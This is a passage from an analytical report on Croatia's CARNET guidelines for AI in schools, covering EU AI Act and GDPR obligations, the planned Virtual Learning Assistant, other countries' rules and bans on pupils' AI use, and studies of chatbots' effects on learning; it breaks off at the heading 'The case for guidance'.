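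The school also needs a contract that lets the provider handle the data only on the school's instructions, which prevents it from using pupils' conversations to train its models. Licences for schools often include such terms, while free private accounts usually don't. Bertel and colleagues suggest asking where the servers are and whether the school can choose a service with servers in the EU. Sending data outside the EU can be legal, but it requires additional safeguards.

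Finally, a school has to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. This is a written analysis of what data the tool uses, whether the school needs it, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Under criteria published by European data protection authorities, processing that meets two of them usually requires an assessment. Two of the criteria are that the people affected are vulnerable, which includes children, and that the technology is used in an innovative way, which is often true of AI. A chatbot with accounts for a whole class will therefore probably need an assessment, but the demonstration on the teacher's screen won't.

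CARNET or the ministry could write a model assessment for each common tool and let schools add what is specific to them, so that every school doesn't have to assess the same chatbot from scratch. From December 2027 public schools will also have to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Under the Omnibus, they can reuse the relevant parts of their data protection assessment.

If a school breaks data protection law, a parent can complain to AZOP, the Croatian data protection agency, which can order the school to stop using the tool. The guidelines have no comparable complaints procedure.

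### Three tools, step by step

To classify a tool, a school can first ask whether the Act bans it, then whether its purpose is one of the four uses in Annex III, and finally whether an exemption applies. Each tool also needs a separate check for compliance with the GDPR.

A chatbot that drafts a lesson on the water cycle doesn't infer anyone's emotions, so the ban on inferring emotions doesn't apply. It also doesn't admit, evaluate, place or monitor pupils, so it isn't high-risk and needs no exemption. The school has only its AI literacy duty, and the provider must make clear that users are dealing with AI. The GDPR has little bearing on pupils as long as the teacher doesn't describe them in the prompt.

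The answer could change with the use. If the teacher asks the same chatbot to write a test, it is probably still doing only preparatory work, much like the Commission's example of a tool that suggests assessment questions. If she pastes in 25 essays and asks for grades, she is using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose in this way can become its provider. Legislators probably did not have this case in mind, but from December 2027 a school could in theory take on duties meant for software companies. This is a strong reason for schools to explicitly ban staff from grading with ordinary chatbots in their rules.

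The EU AI Act doesn't ban automatic essay graders. But because a grader's purpose is to evaluate learning outcomes, it is high-risk if its marks count towards the final grade, even when the teacher can change them. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks is unlikely to apply, because proposing a mark goes beyond such a task. A system that evaluates each pupil's performance from personal data will also often be profiling, which rules out the exemption.

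The main duties start on 2 December 2027, subject to the grace period. The provider will have to manage risks, check the quality of its training data and document how the system works. The school will have to follow the provider's instructions, appoint a competent overseer and tell pupils that a high-risk system is helping to grade them. If the tool only writes comments on drafts and nobody uses them for grading, it isn't high-risk and the school has none of these duties.

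The GDPR applies in both cases, because essays reveal a lot about their writers. The school needs a legal basis, a contract with the provider and almost certainly an impact assessment. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A final grade that decides admission to a gymnasium could well be such a decision, even if a teacher clicks "confirm" without reading the essay, because that adds no real human judgment.

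Schools may not use webcam exam monitoring that infers emotions from pupils' faces. The ban has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so catching cheats doesn't qualify, and a parent's consent doesn't lift the ban. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and neither the Omnibus nor the grace period delays it.

A vendor might respond by switching off the emotion feature. The tool would then be legal, but it would count as high-risk from December 2027 because it monitors pupils during tests. EPALE lists eye-tracking to detect forbidden materials in online exams as permitted, provided it doesn't infer emotions. Under the GDPR, the school would still need to justify filming pupils, probably in their bedrooms.

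It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act bans a program that reports a "likely intention to cheat" from eye movements. *Teaching without emotions*, a post on a blog about AI law, says it does, but overstates Article 5 by claiming that it covers intentions as well as emotions. The passage quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* mentions only emotions, although the Act's general definition of emotion recognition includes intentions. Until a court decides, the safer choice for a school is a tool that reports what happened, such as a second person entering the room, and leaves the teacher to judge what the pupil intended.

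## The guidelines in Croatia and the EU since April 2026

Until the AI Act's main duties for schools begin in December 2027, the guidelines will change lessons only if teachers know them and schools base their own rules on them. CARNET tries to reach teachers mainly through training. Schools can get help writing rules from a handbook by CroAI, the AI association that works with CARNET on BrAIn.

### Teacher training

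CARNET trains teachers, principals and professional associates through workshops, webinars and online courses. In May 2026 the Croatian government told the Council of the EU that BrAIn also follows a "Teachers for Teachers" model, in which educators learn from each other. The government didn't say how many had taken part.

Learning from colleagues suits the teachers who complained in the 2025 survey that they lacked examples for their own subjects. A chemistry teacher whose class has looked for mistakes in a chatbot's description of an experiment can show a colleague the prompt, the mistakes and what the pupils made of them. But colleagues also pass on bad habits. If the keenest AI user lets a chatbot suggest grades, others may copy that too, so at least one of the teachers involved has to know the guidelines.

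CARNET's online course "Artificial Intelligence in Education" doesn't ensure this. On 28 July 2026, three months after the guidelines came out, its text on introducing AI into schools still cited the European Commission's 2022 ethical guidelines instead of the March 2026 edition. It didn't mention CARNET's own guidelines, so a teacher could finish that part of the course without learning that they existed.

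The text also seems to come from a course for universities. It refers to the e-learning teams that most higher education institutions have, and recommends adding legal advisers and security experts to them and setting up ethics committees. A village primary school has no such staff. Some of the advice does work on a smaller scale, such as testing a tool under controlled conditions before everyone uses it. Two teachers could try a quiz generator for a month with invented pupils and then report to the staff meeting. The recommendation to use AI to support different "learning styles" is weaker, because psychologists have found little evidence that matching lessons to such styles helps pupils learn.

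In another example from CARNET's training material, ChatGPT drafts feedback on an essay. The draft praises the essay's structure and clarity, asks for more examples and suggests adding a source. Nearly any school essay could get the same comment. The instructor supposedly saves time without sacrificing pedagogical quality, but that is true only if the instructor has read the essay and can tell whether the comment fits. The next example uses Perplexity, an AI search tool, in both formative and summative assessment. Teachers who follow it for summative assessment should consult the guidelines as they do so.

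CARNET could fix most of this in an afternoon by adding the guidelines to the course and linking each example to the relevant passage.

### Use in schools and Croatian reactions

It is unclear how many schools use the guidelines or have based their own rules on them. CARNET's announcement and the government's note to the Council contain no figures on this, but they appeared within two weeks of each other, too early for any school to have done much. The 240 schools in the government's note piloted the AI course and do not necessarily use the guidelines.

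Download figures wouldn't help much either, since a teacher can download a document and never open it. Counting the schools that have added AI to their house rules would be more useful. The Catholic University's researchers are running their main study this school year, and they could ask principals whether their school has written rules on AI and whether anyone consulted the guidelines when writing them.

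The reaction in Croatia is also unclear. Neither the announcement nor the note includes a comment from a teachers' union, a parents' group or an outside researcher, and official announcements are unlikely to include criticism.

A union could object that checking everything a chatbot produces is extra work and that nobody has reduced teachers' hours to make time for it. CARNET could only refer the union to the ministry, as it did when teachers asked about workload in the AI course. Parents could object that the guidelines promise them only guidance, although most of them wanted insight into their children's conversations with AI. Since CARNET intends to keep revising the guidelines, it would do well to collect such objections and publish them with its replies.

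### A handbook of more than 900 pages

Teachers who need more detail can use Karlo Knežević's free digital handbook, *Korištenje alata umjetne inteligencije u školama* ("Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools"), which CroAI published in November 2026. According to Bug.hr, it has more than 900 pages, with 28 chapters in seven parts, and takes its examples from Croatian schools. Readers don't need to know any programming.

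Knežević takes teachers through four levels: talking to a language model, preparing and assessing lessons, building small tools, and connecting those tools. Everyone starts at the first level and can stop at any point, so a teacher who only wants a better worksheet can skip the later chapters on building an assistant or a small app for the class.

In one of the advanced topics, Knežević shows how to run a language model on one's own computer, which could be very useful for privacy. An essay that a teacher pastes into such a model stays on the laptop, so no provider sees it. But the GDPR still applies, and a model small enough for a school laptop will usually give worse feedback than a large commercial one.

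The handbook also explains in one place what data protection law, the AI Act and CARNET's guidelines ask of teachers.

The guidelines and the handbook differ greatly in their level of detail:

| Task | CARNET's guidelines | Knežević's handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing lessons | Planning and differentiated instruction are suitable uses | Recipes for a lesson plan and a worksheet at three levels |
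| Assessing essays | AI may give feedback, but the teacher controls the grade | A recipe for writing the feedback |
| Protecting data | Privacy is a risk to manage | A list of data never to enter, and how to check a tool's settings |
| Keeping pupils honest | Pupils should use AI transparently | A declaration of AI use, and tasks that pupils can't copy |
| Running the school | Principals ensure safe, equitable and lawful use | A template for school rules and 14 printable checklists |
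| Informing parents | Parents should receive guidance | A ready-made notice |

This division is sensible because Knežević can update the handbook's 88 prompts in its online repository while CARNET's principles stay the same. The repository also has invented data for practice.

The handbook's main drawback is its length. At two minutes a page, its 900 pages take 30 hours to read, almost as long as a year of the BrAIn course. Few teachers will read all of it, and they don't need to. The checklists and the seven 90-minute workshops are probably the most practical parts, because a group of subject teachers can work through one in an afternoon.

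The template for school rules fills the biggest gap in the official guidance, but it's also the easiest part to misuse. A principal can insert the school's name in the Word file and have the board adopt it without anyone discussing the rules. BrAIn recommends that schools write their rules together with teachers and pupils, partly because a template can't account for each school's circumstances. A rule that pupils must declare their use of AI works differently for ten-year-olds, who mostly use it with their teacher, than for eighteen-year-olds writing a long paper at home.

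CroAI is a BrAIn partner, so the handbook isn't an independent assessment of the guidelines. It is also unofficial, and a teacher who cites it to an angry parent may not persuade them. CARNET could check the template against the guidelines and publish the two together, so that hundreds of principals wouldn't have to judge it alone.

### The Virtual Learning Assistant

With the Virtual Learning Assistant, CARNET is trying to give pupils a tutor designed for Croatian schools. According to the government's note to the Council of the EU, pupils can reach the assistant at any time by text or voice, and it speaks Croatian and adapts to each pupil's needs and pace. It supports a wide range of subjects and should eventually cover the whole curriculum. Teachers are to set the learning goals and guide the process.

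The assistant was in its final testing phase in May 2026, and the government gave no launch date. It isn't clear whether pupils outside the tests could use it by December.

Pupils will have to opt in to the assistant with their parents' consent. Schools already manage consents under the GDPR through a CARNET portal, which CARNET upgraded as part of BrAIn, according to its *Privacy Policy*. The portal would be a natural place to collect the parents' consent, though CARNET may have other plans.

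The government also promises that the assistant will work "without sharing sensitive student data, such as grades". This probably means that the marks in e-Dnevnik don't reach the assistant. If so, a leak from the assistant couldn't expose a pupil's school record, and the assistant couldn't treat a pupil as weak because of an old grade.

An assistant that adapts to a pupil needs information about what the pupil can do. Suppose a girl in grade 8 asks for help with Pythagoras' theorem. The assistant explains it and sets an exercise, and when she makes a mistake with the square root, it gives her an easier one. To adapt to her again the next day, it has to store that mistake. After a few months it may hold a more detailed record of her mathematics than e-Dnevnik, even without her grades. Her voice, if she speaks to it, and anything she mentions about her family are also personal data.

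So what the assistant stores, how long it stores it, and who can read it matter more than whether it receives grades. The government's note doesn't cover these three points. Teachers might reasonably want to know which exercises a pupil struggled with, but pupils will ask fewer honest questions if they think their teacher is reading them.

#### The computing centre

The government is also developing what it calls a "Mini AI Data Center / Supercomputer" to store and process educational data in Croatia. Pupils' questions would go to machines under Croatian control, running a model adapted to the Croatian language and school system. The government stresses open-source AI, meaning models that others can download and run, so that no foreign company could change the terms or switch the service off.

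Keeping the data in Croatia avoids the legal problems of sending it outside the EU and gives CARNET control over updates. It doesn't ensure that the assistant's answers are correct or determine who in Croatia may see the data. To stay independent, CARNET will have to keep paying for electricity, staff and eventually new hardware after the machines are installed, and BrAIn's funding ends in 2029.

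For now, Croatian schools depend heavily on American companies. CARNET offers them Microsoft and Google services, and the examples in its training are ChatGPT and Perplexity, which are also American.

#### Does the design follow the guidelines?

In theory, the assistant follows the guidelines on privacy well. Consent, the absence of grades and data processing within Croatia address the risk of large-scale data collection that Cedefop lists in its summary.

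Human oversight is harder to judge, because the guidelines call for it to be continuous, while the assistant's main attraction is that a pupil can use it at ten in the evening, when no teacher is watching. A teacher who sets a goal on Monday and reads a summary on Friday has some oversight, but may not notice that the assistant explained something wrongly on Tuesday. This gap may be acceptable when a pupil is practising fractions, but it is more worrying if the pupil starts telling the assistant about problems at home, since somebody has to decide in advance when an adult should find out.

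CARNET would also have to show that the assistant clearly adds educational value. The European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) describes a Commission review of the research, which found that educational AI tools generally lead to better learning than general-purpose ones and that pupils benefit more when AI supports their own thinking. A tutor that asks what the pupil has tried so far could therefore be much better than an ordinary chatbot, while one that writes the homework on request would be little different. The government didn't tell the Council which of these the assistant does, or how often its answers in Croatian are wrong. CARNET could use the test results to publish both.

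Unequal access may also become a problem. Pupils whose parents refuse consent cannot use the assistant as a free tutor in the evening. This is acceptable while the assistant is optional, but it would be unfair if teachers began to set homework that depends on it.

The promises about the assistant also don't clearly cover the rest of BrAIn's "smart recommendations", which include peer comparisons and early warnings. According to CARNET's project page, a planned communication platform for schools would give that system more data, including data on users' habits. The assistant could handle data carefully while the recommendation system collects a great deal, so parents should ask about each separately before they consent.

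### Croatia's presentation and the ministers' conclusions

Croatia presented BrAIn at the meeting of EU education ministers on 11 and 12 May 2026, under "any other business", where governments inform their colleagues without a vote. The government called the project a "replicable approach" and offered to share the curriculum, the guidelines and its technical solutions. Other countries can easily copy the guidelines, but a data centre and a tutor in the national language are much harder to reproduce, especially without a project budget that comes mostly from the EU.

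At the same meeting the ministers approved conclusions on teachers in the age of AI. The Croatian version, the Council of the EU's *Zaključci Vijeća o učiteljima i nastavnicima u doba umjetne inteligencije (UI)* (2026), has 66 points and is not legally binding. Much of it resembles CARNET's guidelines, including the points that schools should use AI tools where they add pedagogical value, that teachers' professional judgment remains essential, and that AI should support teachers without replacing them. The guidelines had been out for less than three weeks, so they are unlikely to have influenced the ministers. Both texts probably drew on the same European discussions.

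The ministers asked more of governments than CARNET could. They said governments should consider how AI affects teachers' workload, assessment and administrative tasks. They also said that teachers need supportive working conditions, including help from educational technologists, and that schools should act as a whole so that the burden doesn't fall on individual teachers. A Croatian union that wanted time for training could quote the conclusions to the country's minister, whose government took part in the meeting.

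The Council of the EU also called on member states to involve teachers in developing and evaluating AI initiatives. Croatia seems to have done this better for the curriculum than for the guidelines, so the next revision of the guidelines would be a good time to involve them.

The Virtual Learning Assistant fits the ministers' aim of making Europe less dependent on AI tools from elsewhere, and their preference for tools based on pedagogical principles over general-purpose ones. But the ministers also worry about excessive screen use among younger pupils and about AI's effect on the environment, and an assistant available day and night could make both worse.

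### The Commission's November package

On 5 November 2026 the European Commission presented a package on education and skills, prompted more by poor results than by AI. In PISA 2025, the OECD's international tests, 33.9% of the EU's 15-year-olds underachieved in mathematics and 31.3% in reading, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026) lists digital tools and AI as one of the package's four priorities, along with basic skills, the teaching profession and vocational education.

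The most concrete AI measure is a certificate of AI literacy, which the Commission plans to pilot from the 2027/28 school year. It would go to successful 15-year-olds, according to Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026). The BrAIn course looks like good preparation, but only about 1% of Croatian pupils took part in its pilot. If Croatia joins the certificate pilot, it will have to offer the certificate to a small group, expand the course quickly, or teach the content in compulsory subjects. The last option would reach the most pupils, but BrAIn has so far avoided it.

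The Commission proposed an "EU Teachers Agenda", which covers careers, working conditions and training. Xinhua reports that it also stresses teachers' agency in deciding how schools use AI. Croatia's guidelines likewise leave the teacher to judge whether a tool is worth using. A "Healthy Screens Pledge" with advice on screen time and online safety is closer to BrAIn's separate recommendations on well-being than to the guidelines.

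None of this forces Croatia to change the guidelines. The Teachers Agenda is a proposed Council recommendation, which member states still have to approve and which won't bind them if they do. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026), dated 24 November, acknowledges that member states are responsible for what schools teach. Five days earlier, ministers had approved another set of conclusions, the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026), which says people at all stages of life should be able to engage with AI critically and responsibly.

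### Juraj Bilić and the Council of Europe

Croatia may have more influence in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Bug.hr's *Hrvatska dobila potpredsjednika Odbora za umjetnu inteligenciju i obrazovanje Vijeća Europe* (3 November 2026) reports that the Council's committee on AI and education unanimously elected Juraj Bilić as vice-chair at its second plenary meeting. Bilić leads BrAIn and is CARNET's assistant director for AI. Before that, he designed and ran e-Schools.

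Bug.hr credits him with making Croatia one of the few countries to have introduced AI into the primary-school curriculum. This is generous, because the activity is extracurricular. Still, few people have as much experience of introducing technology in a whole country's schools, including dealing with practical problems such as cabling, licences and teachers' lack of time.

Bilić's election matters because the committee supported further work on a legal instrument for AI in education. The Council of Europe can adopt recommendations, which aren't binding, or conventions, which bind the states that ratify them. A convention could give parents and pupils firmer protection than CARNET's guidelines do, and Croatia would have to apply it to its own systems if it ratified it. Bilić would then have helped to shape the rules for the kind of learning assistant his project is building. His practical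 knowledge is useful, but the committee should also hear from people with no stake in such a system.

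## Guidance or prohibition: other countries' rules and the evidence on learning

Croatia's guidelines allow pupils of any age to use AI if a teacher supervises them and the tool clearly adds educational value. Several other authorities took a stricter approach in 2026. Norway advised primary schools to keep generative AI away from pupils almost entirely, New York City and Los Angeles announced bans, and Denmark tightened advice that had resembled Croatia's. Supporters of both approaches accept that AI can help or harm learning depending on how pupils use it, but they disagree about how far schools can control that use, and from what age.

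### Norway's near-ban is also advice

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced Norway's policy on 19 June 2026. *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* (Stan, 2026) reported that the country would bar children aged 6 to 13 from using generative AI in school. However, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, the government asked its Directorate for Education and Training to issue national recommendations. Norway's policy therefore seems to have much the same legal status as Croatia's guidelines.

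The content of Norway's rules is very different. In grades 1–7 (ages 6 to 13), schools should give pupils almost no access to AI. In grades 8–10 (ages 14 to 16), pupils can start using it gradually and cautiously, but only once their teachers know enough about it. In upper secondary school (ages 17 to 19), they should learn to use AI well, as preparation for further study and work. The rules take effect when the new school year starts in late August, according to Ammon News' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026), which also gives the ages.

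As an exception, pupils who need AI-based tools in lessons will keep them, so a ten-year-old with dyslexia who dictates her texts could presumably continue. The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, also said that good AI can help with language teaching and with adapting teaching to individual pupils, and she asked the directorate to look into both. Younger pupils should still learn about AI, but they don't need to use it themselves until they have the most important skills.

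Nordtun argued that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-regulation to use AI well. Støre worried that uncritical use makes pupils more likely to skip important steps in learning (Sørbø and Elster, 2026, *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*). The government also pointed to falling results in international tests. One in four Norwegian pupils reads below the OECD's minimum for further schooling and work.

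The test results are weaker support for the government's argument than they look. The latest PISA results available in June came from spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused that decline. Newer results in September showed weaker reading again. *Pisa-nedturen* (Bucher, 2026) reports that screen use, changed reading habits and too little reading practice were put forward as possible explanations, and that teachers wanted more reading at home. The government's argument is stronger as an argument about priorities. If a quarter of pupils read badly, lesson time should go to reading first, whatever caused the problem. The government's proposal to guarantee pupils printed textbooks by law fits that reasoning, and so does Nordtun's remark that Norway mustn't repeat the mistake of handing digital devices to young pupils uncritically.

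Norway had tried something closer to Croatia's approach. In June 2024, *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI*, from the education directorate Udir, advised shielding the youngest pupils but left school owners (usually municipalities) to judge whether offering AI tools was appropriate, and stressed that pupils should learn to use them. Two years later, 65% of primary-school leaders and 89% of lower-secondary leaders reported that their pupils used AI. The new recommendations therefore withdraw AI tools that many primary pupils were already using.

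Norway's teachers' union, Utdanningsforbundet, welcomed clearer guidelines, but its leader called removing access for all primary pupils very intrusive. Ola Svenneby of the opposition party Høyre thought the government was "surprisingly passive", because parliament had already voted unanimously in May for clear, age-appropriate guidelines. The directorate was still finding out what happens in schools, and that same month it received *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* (Marti, Rønning and Johansen, 2026), a report on interviews with 27 principals.

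The parliamentary motion behind that vote was about cheating. According to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra utdannings- og forskningskomiteen om Representantforslag fra stortingsrepresentantene Monica Molvær*, the motion's sponsors also wanted to change the exams and give every school a secure browser for written assessments throughout the year. Such a browser blocks other websites and programs while pupils write. It would be useful in Croatia with or without a ban, because teachers could be much surer who wrote an essay.

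Norwegian schools still make the binding rules themselves. In August Nordtun therefore had to ask municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in their rules of conduct, according to Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026).

### Denmark changes its mind

Denmark's case is more awkward for CARNET, because Danish schools had a test of educational value first. In June 2025, the Danish Ministry of Children and Education's *Anbefalinger om brug af generativ AI i undervisningen i folkeskolen* advised teachers to use generative AI only when it made sense for the subject and for teaching, and to discuss with pupils when and how they could use it. Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported that each school's board approves teaching resources and that Denmark had no national guidelines on how to build AI into lessons.

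On 25 November 2026 the Danish education agency published guidance on AI in schools. B.T.'s *Minister* (2026) reports that teaching in grades 1–9 should now assume that pupils work without generative AI. Pupils can use it from grade 7 at the earliest, and only where it helps them learn the subject. From grade 4 they should learn how the technology works. This is not a general ban, but pupils of all ages could previously use AI where it helped them learn, and now only older pupils can.

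The survey figures that the ministry released at the same time are not overwhelming evidence for tightening the rules. Of the pupils asked in grades 6 and 8, 44% use AI for school tasks, in lessons or at home. Among those users, 70% use it to explain things they don't understand, 68% to get ideas, and 23% to get an answer without solving the task themselves. That last group is about 10% of all the pupils asked (0.44 × 0.23), though some pupils will have kept quiet about copying. Teachers are more worried than the pupils' answers would suggest. In grade 8, 84% of them fear that some pupils cheat with AI.

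A better explanation for the change may be that only 29% of school leaders said their school had common guidelines on AI. If most schools hadn't turned the 2025 advice into their own rules after more than a year, a national default at least gives their teachers something to follow. CARNET should find out soon whether a larger share of Croatian schools have common guidelines.

### New York City and Los Angeles

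The two largest school districts in the United States announced bans in September 2026. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026), New York City's ban covers student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium applies to all students.

American middle schools usually end with grade 8, when pupils are 13 or 14, so New York's cutoff comes about a year later than Norway's. Los Angeles differs from both because its moratorium includes 17-year-olds, who will be working or studying with these tools a year later. Norway's argument that children should learn to read and write first hardly applies to them. A moratorium is at least temporary and could give a district time to choose tools and train teachers, but it will only postpone the problem if nobody uses the time that way.

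An American district runs its own schools, so it can instruct staff and block websites on its network. CARNET can't do either by publishing guidelines. But a district can't block websites on a pupil's phone at home. New York City already tried a block on ChatGPT, imposing it on school devices and networks in January 2023 and dropping it that May.

| Authority | Form | Pupils' own use of generative AI |
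|---|---|---|
| Croatia | Advisory guidelines | Supervised use at any school age, where it clearly adds value |
| Norway | National recommendations | Almost none in grades 1–7, cautious use in grades 8–10, normal part of learning after that |
| Denmark | National guidelines | None before grade 7 as a starting point, then only where it helps pupils learn the subject |
| New York City | District ban | None in elementary and middle schools |
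| Los Angeles | District moratorium | None for any student |
| Scotland | National guidance within local authority permissions | The teacher decides |

### Scotland, Slovenia and Latvia

Scotland's guidance is the closest to Croatia's. The core principles in the Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools* let teachers decide whether, when and how to use AI in their classrooms. They set no minimum age, but they say pupils should learn about AI and use it "in appropriate contexts", with the child's best interests as a primary consideration.

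Scotland is clearer than Croatia about who approves tools. Teachers there can use only what their local authority allows, and the authority has its own legal duties under data protection law. The authority can also check a tool once for dozens of schools. A Croatian teacher who wants to know whether a chatbot is acceptable has to ask the principal, who may know no more than the teacher.

The two countries agree almost completely on grading. Scottish teachers must oversee any AI that assesses pupils, and AI must not make decisions on behalf of teachers or schools. Scotland also forbids using AI applications or their output to monitor teachers' performance. That protects teachers from crude surveillance, but it could also stop a principal from using a grading program's records to identify a teacher who accepts every suggested mark. The Scottish Government tells schools and local authorities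 to consult teachers' unions, pupils and parents when they update their digital policies, so teachers could at least discuss that trade-off beforehand.

In Slovenia, the National Education Institute published recommendations for planning lessons with generative AI. In *Didaktična priporočila in usmeritve za načrtovanje in pripravo zapisa primera dobre rabe*, Krapše, Dermota and colleagues (2026) focus much more on how to teach than on what to permit. They want teachers to be competent before they plan such lessons, because only a competent teacher can tell when AI adds value and when to limit it. They also want pupils to recall what they already know before they open a chatbot.

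A biology teacher starting on photosynthesis could, for instance, have everyone write down from memory what a plant needs and why before asking a chatbot. Pupils who think that plants get their food from the soil will find out that they were wrong when they read the chatbot's explanation. If they had asked the chatbot first, they might have agreed with the explanation and still kept the old idea. When a pupil's knowledge is shaky, Krapše and colleagues recommend going more slowly, with basic questions, simple explanations and several sources. This advice is more useful to a teacher than the instruction to use AI where it adds value, and CARNET could adopt it without changing any principle.

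The Slovene authors justify this partly by citing the danger of "cognitive debt", meaning that pupils save effort now and remember or understand less later. Their main evidence is a 2025 MIT study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with and without AI. It had only 54 participants, all adults, so it is weak evidence for claims about schoolchildren. The advice to recall first doesn't depend on this study, because psychologists have long known that retrieving something from memory strengthens the memory.

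Latvia also has guidelines for primary and secondary schools. Better Internet for Kids, an EU-supported online safety portal, describes them as practical recommendations that schools can use as a basis for their own AI policies. According to the August 2026 slides *Metodiskie ieteikumi mākslīgā intelekta (MI) izmantošanai izglītībā* (Ozoliņa, 2026), a state education agency began in spring 2025 with seminars for subject teachers and surveys of teachers and pupils. It produced its recommendations on teaching with AI at the end of that year. In 2026 it moved on to discussions with whole schools about rules and safety, and a group of "AI leader schools" is testing solutions in practice.

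Croatia went through the first half of this sequence with its pilot course, survey and guidelines. Danish schools seem to have missed the discussions in schools, which take far more staff time than writing a document.

### The Turkish experiment

The best-known test of how chatbots affect learning took place in Turkey in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils in mathematics lessons. They randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, so differences in the results are unlikely to come from keener pupils choosing AI.

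Each class had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, pupils solved practice problems, and then everyone took a test on the same material without books or laptops. The groups differed only in what pupils could use during practice. One group had its usual books and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot that worked like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor version, which ran on the same model (OpenAI's GPT-4) but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly make.

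| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Test score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative changes. If a class without AI scored 30 out of 100 on both the practice and the test, a comparable class with the plain chatbot would score about 44 in practice and 25 on the test. A class with the tutor would score about 68 in practice and roughly 30 on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think that both tools worked very well.

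Pupils with the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer, so they got through the exercises without practising. On average they didn't realise that they had learned less, and pupils with the tutor believed they had done better on the test than they had.

The tutor avoided the harm, but its users did no better on the test than classmates with a textbook. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a well-designed tutor is good for learning, though it is usually cited as proof of this. A Norwegian minister could fairly ask why a school should pay for a tool, train teachers and prepare hints for every problem if results don't improve.

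The study is limited as evidence for schools in 2026. GPT-4 answered these problems correctly only about half the time, and current models would rarely get them wrong. Better explanations might help pupils who read them, but pupils who copy would get higher practice scores and have even less reason to think, so the gap between practice and test scores could grow. The test also came straight after the practice, and four sessions can't show what happens over a school year. The pupils were in high school, so their results don't show how a chatbot would affect an eight-year-old.

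### Few studies can show cause and effect

Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that a Stanford review from November 2026 examined 1,686 papers and found only 52, or about 3%, that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

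The European Commission is more confident. The September 2026 abstract of *Friend or foe?*, by the Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, says the benefits of generative AI ultimately depend on how people use it. Experiments link constructive use to better results and mechanical use to worse ones, and the directorate-general adds that PISA 2025 "confirmed" this. But PISA tests each pupil once, so, like the Croatian survey, it can't establish cause. Pupils who question a chatbot's answers may already have been good at school.

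The claim that AI's effect on learning depends on how pupils use it is right but incomplete. There is decent evidence that letting AI do the work is bad for learning, but much patchier evidence that using it well beats an ordinary good lesson.

Some newer trials are more encouraging. The World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. Those offered a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test, a large effect for six weeks. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so part of the gain could have come from additional hours with a teacher. How much cannot be determined from the trial.

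The AI tutoring trial that Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran in five British secondary schools in 2025 has a better comparison. When pupils got a mathematics question wrong, some chatted with a human tutor and others with an AI tutor, with a human tutor checking each AI message before it was sent. The checkers approved about three-quarters of the messages with little or no editing. Pupils helped by the AI were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve the first problems on the next topic than those helped by a human tutor. The trial had only 165 pupils, so the true difference could easily be smaller or zero. Still, it is evidence for AI under close human oversight. Few schools could afford that oversight for every pupil, because a teacher with a class of 25 can't check every message.

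None of these trials involved children in the first grades of primary school. Norway restricts AI use for that age group and Croatia permits it, but neither policy is supported by trials with children that young.

### The case for a ban

The best argument for keeping AI away from younger pupils is that delaying it by mistake would do less harm than allowing it by mistake. A child who first uses a chatbot at 13 has probably lost little, because the tools get easier to use every year and whatever a nine-year-old learns about writing prompts will be out of date by secondary school. Being unable to write a paragraph alone at 13 is a much bigger problem, and it affects every subject. When the evidence for a benefit is so limited, waiting looks sensible.

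A ban is also easier for teachers to apply. Croatia's value test requires them to predict what pupils will do with a tool, while a rule such as "not before grade 7" requires no training and parents can understand it.

Pupils will use AI at home even if schools ban it. In Denmark 44% of the pupils asked already use it for schoolwork, and in Croatia about a quarter of primary pupils use it for learning almost daily. If a school never mentions chatbots, parents have to deal with them, and some parents will do this much better than others. This is a reason to teach pupils about AI, which schools can do without letting them use it. For example, a teacher can put a chatbot's wrong answer on the board and have the class find the mistake. Norway and Denmark both want younger pupils to learn about AI.

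An age-based rule treats very different uses alike. It stops an open chatbot from writing a pupil's story, which is good, but it could also stop a spelling tutor that gives hints but not answers. Exceptions can fix this only if schools interpret them generously. If parents need a diagnosis or a long application to get speech-to-text for their child, those who are good with paperwork will get it first.

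Bans also do little to stop pupils from using AI for homework. The Turkish pupils did badly because they let the chatbot solve exercises for them, which is easier at home than in class. A ban at school may make such use harder to detect, since pupils won't admit to using something the school prohibits. Setting less homework that counts towards the grade, or having pupils write in class, would probably be more effective than a ban.

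### The case for guidance

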